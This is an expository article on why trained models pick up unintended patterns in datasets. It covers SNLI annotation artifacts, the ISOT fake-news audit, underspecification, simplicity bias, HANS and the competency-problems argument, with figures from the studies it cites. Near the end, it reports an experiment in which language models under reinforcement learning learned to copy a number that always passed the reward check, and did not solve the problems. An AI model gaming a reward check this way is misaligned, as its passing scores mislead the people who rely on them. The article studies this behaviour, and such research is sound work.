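# Competency problems: why models trained on large datasets learn unintended patterns, and how to build and audit benchmarks

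## How a dataset stands in for a task

In supervised machine learning, a computer learns to perform a task from examples instead of written rules. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer that someone has recorded as correct. A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as the presence of a given word, and a model is a rule for predicting labels from features. During training, a program adjusts the model until its answers match the labels on most of the examples. A spam filter, an example in Google's introduction for developers, learns to associate certain features of an email strongly with the label "spam" without anyone specifying which features to use.

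A designer who wants a model to perform a task, for example recognising spam, trains it on labelled examples. Any pattern that predicts the labels helps the model fit those examples, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the task. Researchers have found such patterns in many benchmark datasets, and they disagree about which ones are faults. Much of the debate goes back to *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which gave that name to tasks in which no feature on its own should favour any label.

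### Why an ordinary test misses a shared pattern

To find out whether training has worked, researchers test the model on examples they held back from training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split into training and test data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. A test set that many groups use becomes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare models. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) also says that the research community takes the benchmark to represent some task or ability. A model can score well even if the benchmark does not represent that task or ability.

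The dataset is usually split at random into training and test sets, so both have the same sources, writers and instructions. This same-distribution test detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help on new ones, but it cannot detect a rule that relies on a pattern present in both sets.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small neural network trained on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers varied the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned a rule about location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying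 by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures from the same distribution, so a test score on those pictures can't show which rule the network has learned.

An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the label without requiring the ability the task is meant to test. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that relies on such a pattern. A dataset can contain an artifact that a particular model does not use. In the toy problem, the fixed positions are the artifact, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. This type of network is designed to respond to a shape in the same way wherever it appears.

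### The Stanford corpus

Language researchers encountered the problem on a large scale after they had overcome a shortage of examples. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if it might be either. Researchers valued the task because it seemed to require nearly everything involved in understanding a language.

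In 2015 the standard hand-labelled datasets for this task had fewer than a thousand examples each, and a newer one had 4,500 for training. Neural networks, which need many examples to fit their many adjustable parameters, had not been competitive on it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues therefore used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as other resources of its type, and some 2,500 workers contributed to it.

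A worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses that were already labeled. Because workers wrote one caption of each kind, the labels were almost perfectly balanced, and blind guessing is right about a third of the time. In the one example in the instructions, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the new captions were "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

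No photo caption from the main source appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. To check the labels, four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and for 98% of these pairs at least three of the five labels agreed. This check tested whether each label was right for its pair of sentences, so a corpus can pass it even if the wording of some hypotheses reveals the label.

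### A classifier without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier to predict SNLI labels from the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They repeated the test on MultiNLI, SNLI's 433,000-example successor, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). The classifier labelled 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets correctly, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

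Their experiment is a partial-input probe, in which a model receives only part of each input and its score shows how well that part alone predicts the label. Other such probes give the model the answer options without the question, or a question about an image without the image.

The telltale words differ by label, and most of them point to an easy way of getting the job done.

- For contradictions, workers often negated the caption or swapped in something incompatible. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are strong signs of this label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, point out that photo captions tend to describe activities, and that putting the person to sleep contradicts almost any of them. "Cat" is on the list too, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. On their poster Gururangan and colleagues give the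 case of three dogs racing on a track, which a worker turned into three cats.
- True captions tend to be vaguer than the original. A dog becomes an "animal", a guitar an "instrument", a beach "outdoors", and an exact number turns into "some" or "at least".
- For the "might be true" caption, workers added a detail that the original neither supports nor excludes. Hence "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because", and clauses that supply a purpose.

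Some of these words predict the label almost perfectly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction. Most of the strong words are rare, though, and the classifier reaches 67% by combining many of the workers' habits. The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, presumably because workers made many true captions by deleting words from the original.

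Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much this affected the scores of full models, which read both sentences. They divided the test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap alone does not show how heavily, since an example with a telltale word may also be easy for a model that compares the two sentences properly. The best model's score on the hard part was also far above the one third expected from guessing, even though those examples were selected because their hypotheses mislead, so the model was using the premise to some extent.

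### Instructions and habits

The worked example in the SNLI instructions contains several of the patterns. Its entailment caption replaces dogs with "animals" and a field with "outdoors", and drops the number of dogs. Its neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers, but they could not test this with only one corpus and one set of instructions.

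*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) tested whether crowdworkers repeat patterns from the sample questions in their instructions. It covered 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering, and identified the most frequent word pattern in each set of samples. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. In one benchmark on how long events last, every sample question began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set. For two of the benchmarks, the dominant pattern was much less frequent in questions collected without samples in the instructions, which suggests that the repetition doesn't come only from how people naturally phrase such questions.

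A writer's aim also affects the style of the text. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) studied a benchmark in which a model must pick the right ending for a short story. Some workers had written whole stories, others had written fitting endings for given stories, and others had written incoherent endings. A simple classifier could tell the three kinds of text apart by style, without using the story an ending belonged to.

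Individual writers' habits also shape a dataset. Dataset builders often recruit a small group of reliable workers to write many examples each. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that a model could often recognise the most productive writers from their text. When they split OpenBookQA so that no one had written both training and test questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On MultiNLI, which has more writers and spreads the work more evenly, the same kind of split changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. A random split would have hidden the OpenBookQA drop because it puts each prolific writer's examples in both the training and test sets.

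### Ten datasets, and machines as writers

Poliak and colleagues independently reached the same finding as Gururangan and colleagues at the same time, and extended it. They trained a neural hypothesis-only model on ten inference datasets and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. The figures come from the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the development set.

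| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | Exam questions; workers judged the pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation; workers judged the pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | Small edits to the premise; workers judged the pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
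| SICK | Rule-based rewriting; workers judged the pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions; workers judged the pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Automatic conversion from another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Automatic conversion from another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion from another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers had composed freely, which fits the account of habits and instructions. Other ways of building a dataset can also leave clues to the label. In FN+, a program swapped single words for supposed paraphrases, and the bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences, so grammar alone partly predicted the label. On SPR, the model beat the best published result of 80.6%, for reasons that have more to do with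 facts about the world than with workers' habits.

Language models can now write such hypotheses much more cheaply than people, but their writing has its own patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and collected a new version of part of the corpus from each. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86% and 96% on these versions, compared with 72% on the human one. A simple classifier given only the ten most informative words still scored above 60% on the machine-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 had written "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The worked example in the instructions again influenced the hypotheses. Its true caption begins with "There", which became a strong sign of entailment in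 the machine-written sets, though it had not been one in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used the raw output, whereas most projects that build datasets this way filter it first.

Hypothesis-only checks have since become routine for new inference datasets, but their results need careful interpretation. In the check for *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, two Gemma models scored between 21 and 29 without the premise, below the 33.3 given as chance, and between 77 and 88 with it. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's picks for a label that are right with the share of that label's cases it finds. If the score is an even average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets only about 17. A score in the twenties could therefore come from a model that mostly answers "neutral" when the premise is missing. Training a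 classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses, as the 2018 studies did, is a stricter check.

### A benchmark on which models score 99%

The ISOT corpus, a collection of "fake" and "real" news that many studies use, plainly shows the gap between score and task. Verma (2026) audited it in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* after noting that published accuracies above 99% are surprising for such a difficult task, since deciding whether a report is true generally requires evidence from outside the text. All 21,417 real articles in the corpus come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

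Each of Verma's probes takes a few minutes of computing. The first gives a simple classifier only the "subject" field, a topic tag. The classifier scores an F1 of 1.000 because the real articles carry two tags and the fake ones carry six others. The text also gives away the label, since "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set.

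Removing the topic field, the agency name and the duplicates only lowers the same classifier's score from 0.994 on the raw text to 0.981. It needs only 543 training articles to reach 0.933. Verma then deleted the thousand words that most influenced its decisions, and it still scored 0.926. The remaining clues are differences in house style, spread thinly over the whole text: weekday names and attributions in the agency's articles, and "video" and "featured image" in the others.

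Verma changed the test data to see whether the classifiers were recognising falsehood. Splitting the data by date made almost no difference, as one would expect if publishers keep their style from year to year. Splitting it by topic lowered scores more. The best simple classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but most of that drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test set. After correcting for this, Verma put the score at 0.943. DistilBERT, a pretrained neural network with about 66 million parameters, scored 0.999 on the ordinary split but 0.689 on the topic split after the same correction. It still scored above 0.999 on held-out articles from the training topics, so the usual check before release would not have revealed the problem.

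The last test used LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 short political statements labeled by fact-checkers. Verma reports the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random fake item above a random real one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The three models scored between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so some of the drop may be due to the change of format, as Verma acknowledges. The change of format doesn't affect the perfect score from the topic field, which shows that a model can solve the benchmark without the articles. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can judge the articles.

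### What makes a pattern a fault

Hardly anyone would defend a model's use of the topic tags in the fake-news corpus, or of the word "nobody" as a reason to answer "contradiction". Other cases are less clear. The SPR dataset covers properties of the participants in an event, and the hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premise. Experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and Poliak and colleagues treat this kind of knowledge as a different category from a quirk of the data. The word "animal" predicts entailment in SNLI partly because of the worked example, but a model should also learn that a dog is an animal. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise. A company sorting reviews has good reason to use the word, but a researcher testing language understanding may want to keep a model from relying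 on it.

An SNLI example can contain an artifact and still be correct. Each "nobody" sentence does contradict its caption, and the problem is how often such sentences occur with the contradiction label. To show that a correlation is a fault, researchers therefore have to say which correlations a model should not rely on. The literature calls these correlations spurious. Gardner and colleagues observed that researchers usually don't specify which ones they are. They propose that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Other researchers ask whether changing the feature would change the correct answer, and still others doubt that anyone can remove such correlations without also removing knowledge that a model needs.

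## Why training picks up patterns nobody intended

Researchers disagree about which correlations are faults, but they largely agree on how a model comes to rely on them. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the recorded labels and computes a loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss. The loss depends only on the inputs, labels and predictions. Two rules that make the same predictions on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if the designer would accept one and reject the other.

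Geirhos and colleagues call the rule the designer had in mind the intended solution. It works on the training examples, on new examples from the same distribution, and when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a star appearing in an unusual corner. A shortcut works in the first two cases but fails in the third. No network could work out from the training pictures of stars and moons which rule the designer wanted. If the designer had wanted to sort pictures by the object's position, the location rule would be the intended solution and the shape rule would be the shortcut.

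### Equal scores, different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from this period determine only that difference.

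For example, β = 0.25 with D = 20 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The two versions fit the early counts equally well, but about 48% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D from which the fitting program started.

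Neural networks also start from arbitrary values set by a random seed. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some copies were therefore clearly better than others at handling pixelation, even though their scores on the ordinary test were almost the same.

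The researchers found a similar spread in a shortcut based on gender. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all the versions had similar test scores. They measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 versions. A version could score well without a strong gender association, but nothing in the training procedure favoured those versions.

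A different problem arises when a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the most accurate model for such data has to use the ink. In the stars-and-moons data, the shape rule is already perfect, but other rules fit the data equally well.

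### Why the simpler rule usually wins

Experiments show that training strongly favors simple rules among those that fit the data, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A random choice among those rules would often return the intended one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. If high values of a feature always mean one class and low values the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature, the boundary needs six pieces.

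One of their datasets stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either image is enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

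In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several seven-band features could predict all of them. Networks of six sizes relied entirely on the simple feature and scored between 94% and 95% on the test set. With that feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower a model's score even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

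Shah and colleagues built these datasets to pair one very simple feature with much harder ones, and they only conjecture that the result holds more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also qualifies the digit-and-photograph result. Using a method that treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features, it reports that networks generally do pay attention to the photographs.

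### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, helps explain why a network that has found one good feature may never learn a second. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for that label is −(1 − p). Each example therefore affects training in proportion to its remaining error, 1 − p, and has almost no effect once the model confidently predicts its label.

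Suppose there are 100 examples with two possible labels. An easy feature predicts the right label in 95 of them, and the intended rule predicts it in all 100. Before training, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the error on every example is 0.5 and the total pull toward the intended rule is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The pull toward the easy feature is 95 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 45, because the five exceptions pull the other way. The network still learns the easy feature faster, because changing a few parameters may be enough to use it, while the intended rule requires several parts of the network to develop together.

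Once the network relies on the easy feature enough to be 95% confident in its answers, its error is 0.05 on each of the 95 ordinary examples and 0.95 on each of the five exceptions, where it is confidently wrong. The pull toward the intended rule is now 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, less than a fifth of what it was.

Half of that remaining pull comes from the five exceptions. If the easy feature were right in all 100 examples, the pull would be 5 at 95% confidence and 1 at 99%, and it would keep shrinking toward zero. Exceptions prevent this, but a large network can lower its loss by memorising them instead of learning the intended rule. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment with the 95% feature. The networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, more than the easy feature alone allows, yet their test scores stayed near 95%.

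*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of the effect for two features whose learning is coupled. The stronger the dominant feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other. The proof assumes a simplified, linearised network.

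The same work shows the effect in a network that separates two curved groups of points in a plane. With the original points, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference, but a penalty on large outputs helped. This fits the explanation, since a network that can't become very confident keeps some error on every example, and that error still pushes it to learn the second feature.

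Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable on the test data as it is in training, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that occur in the training set by chance.

### Small changes that alter the answer

In many language tasks, a small change such as adding "not" or swapping the subject and object can reverse the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets do little to make a model learn the effects of such changes. Their argument uses sensitivity, a concept from the study of yes-or-no functions. Suppose each input has d features, each either present or absent, and two inputs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature. The sensitivity of a rule at an input is the number of that input's neighbours that the rule labels differently from the input itself.

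A random sample contains very few neighbours, meaning pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. With 50 binary features there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible inputs, and each has only 50 neighbours. Among a million inputs drawn at random, the expected number of neighbouring pairs is about 0.02, so the sample almost certainly contains none. It therefore doesn't show how sensitive the true rule is, or how often changing one feature changes the label, and a rule with low sensitivity may fit every example. If the learner favours simple rules, and the rules it treats as simple tend to have low sensitivity, it will choose a rule that ignores small changes that should change the label.

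The argument is informal because real sentences are not random combinations of features and, according to Gardner and colleagues, no precise measure of sensitivity exists for a sample of text. It still suggests a remedy, which is to edit existing examples to add the missing neighbours, as in contrast sets.

### HANS, a test of word-order shortcuts

An experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) shows the whole mechanism in natural language inference. The researchers suspected that models were using rules that compare the words of the premise and hypothesis but ignore their structure. Under the broadest rule, a model answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. A narrower rule requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the narrowest requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the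 premise, such as a clause.

To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each rule, five templates produce pairs where the rule is right and five produce pairs where it is wrong. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on the MultiNLI test. The table shows how many MultiNLI training examples support and contradict each rule, followed by BERT's accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%.

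| Rule | A pair on which the rule fails | Training examples for / against | BERT where the rule is right (%) | BERT where the rule is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Unbroken run | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98 | 16 |

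The second and third rules are right in about 95% of the training examples they cover, much like the easy feature in the worked example. The exceptions are also less informative than one would expect from their number, because a model can handle many of them with another shortcut. In 133 of the 261 examples that contradict the first rule, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can answer "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern.

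BERT probably had the knowledge of grammar it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. They argue that MultiNLI contained too little evidence that this knowledge mattered for inference. Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, scoring 76% compared with 97% for linguists, but they were about equally accurate on both labels, so their errors don't look like the product of these rules.

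A model's MultiNLI score poorly predicts its HANS score. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a larger BERT 20 times each, varying only the seeds. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI, and the rank correlation between those scores and the HANS scores was 0.07. A developer who picked the model with the highest MultiNLI score would have learned almost nothing about its use of these shortcuts. These results concern models from 2019 and 2020, but an early comparison cited in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) found that GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after both had trained on MultiNLI.

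### What networks learn first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of training when a model can use either an easy feature or a harder rule. Each input has many features, each equal to +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two features differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these features predicts the label on its own, so with only these two the task would be a competency problem. The easy feature is a third one that agrees with the label in all but a small share of the examples.

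LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a small network learns the third feature first and exponentially fast. As the network becomes confident on the majority of examples, learning slows and the XOR rule stays suppressed. If the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero quickly enough as the number of features grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn XOR if the third feature were absent. If the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well, while retaining the third feature in a separate part of the network.

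*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order of learning in a different setting. The part of a model's output that came from the spurious feature settled much faster than the part that came from the intended one. The paper also proves that, under a certain condition, this happens early in training.

Networks may learn simple patterns partly because those patterns are frequent. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics, and that language models learn early on which word tends to follow which. It then raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that these happen to be simple in nature or in collected data. That could account for HANS, where the simple rules also had far more examples in their favour. It can't easily account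 for the experiment with the seven-band features, where the network relied on the simple feature even though the seven-band features predicted the label more often.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner should abandon a simple rule for a more complex one. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A more complex rule that predicts better has a larger L and a smaller D, so it gives the shorter total once N exceeds the increase in L divided by the decrease in D.

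In the worked example, encoding the labels using the easy feature with 95% confidence takes about 0.29 bits per label, while a perfect rule takes none. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the shorter description overall at about 7,000 examples. If the easy feature is always right, the intended rule saves no bits per label and never becomes the shorter description, however many examples there are. More examples of the same kind therefore help only if they include cases that the easy feature gets wrong. More varied data can include more of these cases, so that fewer examples are needed before the intended rule becomes the shorter description.

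The theory also predicts an upper limit on how much data helps. With enough data, the best compression may come from a still more complex rule that uses cues peculiar to the sources of the training data, and such a rule can fail on a new source. Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on pictures of digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that networks moved between rules in the order the theory predicts. But an ideal compressor only approximates a real network. The networks of Shah and colleagues kept using the 95% feature even though they had enough examples to learn the better ones.

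### Where the intention can come from

A model can't learn which rule the designer intended from examples that fit the intended rule and the shortcut equally well. The designer can bring it closer to the intended rule in other ways, such as choosing an architecture that makes the shortcut hard to use, as a convolutional network does when the shortcut is the location of a star, or including examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

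McCoy and colleagues tried this by adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, which increased its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same. To test whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they left some templates out of the added data. On pairs from withheld templates such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" → "The lawyer saw the banker", where the answer is "not entailed", accuracy rose from 22% to 98%. But on withheld pairs with verbs like "remembered", which do imply that the event happened, accuracy fell from 99% to 43%. The added examples had discouraged the old shortcut without teaching the model which verbs imply that the event happened.

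It is still unclear how many exceptions a model needs, and the number also depends on how the model is trained. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that models that take larger steps during training rely less on spurious features. In its experiment with coloured digits, parts of the network relied increasingly on colour until a large update, probably triggered by an exception the network had got wrong, reset that reliance. Exceptions aren't always enough, however. Ink marks on skin lesions add real information about the label, so a designer who wants a model to do without them has to remove them or collect data in which they no longer help predict the label.

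Instructions convey a designer's intention more directly than labelled examples do. A classifier trained on labelled pairs never receives a description of its task, but a language model can receive one in its input, and it has learned from other text what the words mean. Whether the model follows that description still depends on what further training rewards.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for answers that pass a check. They trained small language models on mathematics problems numbered so that each problem's number was also its answer. These models earned higher rewards than models trained without the pattern. A model with 3 billion parameters that had learned the shortcut did badly when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading.

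The experiment favoured the shortcut, because Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult problems and continued training until the models earned higher rewards than the unaffected ones. Still, even though each problem stated what to solve, the models learned to copy the number because that answer always passed the check.

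## The view that every single-feature correlation is an artifact

Training gives a model no reason to avoid an easy feature, so someone has to decide which features it should not rely on. Gardner and colleagues propose that in tests of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one feature and the label is an artifact.

Suppose an input is a list of d features, x₁ to x_d, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the label y is 0 or 1. Gardner and colleagues call the task a competency problem if p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature i. If you know only that an example contains a particular word, both labels are still equally likely. With three labels, as in natural language inference, each would have a probability of one third. The name alludes to the linguists' term "competence", by which Gardner and colleagues mean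 that people can understand essentially any well-formed sentence in their native language.

### Why "amazing" should not be enough

The argument starts from the observation that understanding a sentence requires combining many parts, most of which reveal little about the whole on their own. The word "amazing" appears in praise, but also after "not", in sarcasm, and in remarks such as "amazing that anyone paid for this", so a competent reader would not judge a review from that word alone.

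A small example illustrates the condition. Suppose every review is one of four phrases. "Amazing" and "not terrible" are positive, and "terrible" and "not amazing" are negative. If the four phrases are equally common, each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so a model must combine words to beat guessing. Now suppose reviewers seldom write "not amazing", so that 90% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. A model can get 90% of those reviews right without handling negation. The words mean the same in both datasets, and only the frequencies have changed. Gardner and colleagues therefore see the correlation as evidence about word frequency in film reviews, and as very little evidence about a machine's ability to understand language.

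"Competency Problems" intends its strict rule for benchmarks that test competence and, it presumes, for the data used to train competent models. It doesn't say that a classifier built to sort real reviews should ignore the word "amazing." It calls the link between that word and praise a red herring when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and a benchmark for that has to control for the link.

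The four phrases also show that the condition applies to the mix of examples as well as to the rule that labels them. A benchmark builder who accepts the condition has to collect examples in proportions that people don't naturally produce. Other researchers object that such balancing cannot fully succeed and may remove knowledge that a model needs.

Gardner and colleagues apply the rule to every task that requires understanding language. It has wide support in natural language inference, since few people think that "cat" or "sleeping" should settle whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the paper's co-authors later applied the argument more narrowly. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) rely on it only for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. In both tasks the label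 describes a relation between two texts, and it is hard to see how one word could establish that relation. The rule is harder to defend for sentiment, because "amazing" expresses approval in most of its uses.

### How a slight preference becomes a correlation

Collecting data that meets the condition is difficult because people have habits and follow the examples in their instructions. Gardner and colleagues represent all such influences with a simple model called rejection sampling. A collector draws an example from an ideal distribution in which no single feature predicts the label. If the example contains a certain feature, such as the word "amazing", and is labeled 0 (negative), the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. The collector keeps all other examples. The model approximates the result of people's biases rather than the way they actually work.

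Let f be the share of examples in the ideal distribution that contain the feature. Half of these have label 1 and half label 0, so on each draw the collector gets an example with the feature and label 1 with probability f/2, and discards an example with probability f × r/2.

Let A be the probability that the example the collector finally keeps has both the feature and label 1. Either the first draw is such an example, or the collector discards the first draw and starts again with the same chances:

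A = f/2 + (f × r/2) × A, which gives A = f / (2 − f × r).

Let B be the probability that the example has the feature, whatever its label. The first draw can now also be an example with label 0 that the collector decides to keep:

B = f/2 + (f/2) × (1 − r) + (f × r/2) × B, which gives B = f × (2 − r) / (2 − f × r).

The probability of label 1 among the examples with the feature is A divided by B:

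p = 1 / (2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out, so a given r has the same effect on rare and common words. For example, suppose 200 draws contain "amazing", 100 of them positive and 100 negative. With r = 0.1, the collector discards 10 of the negative draws, so 100 of the remaining 190 are positive, a share of 0.526. The share rises to 0.667 when r = 0.5 and to 1 when r = 1.

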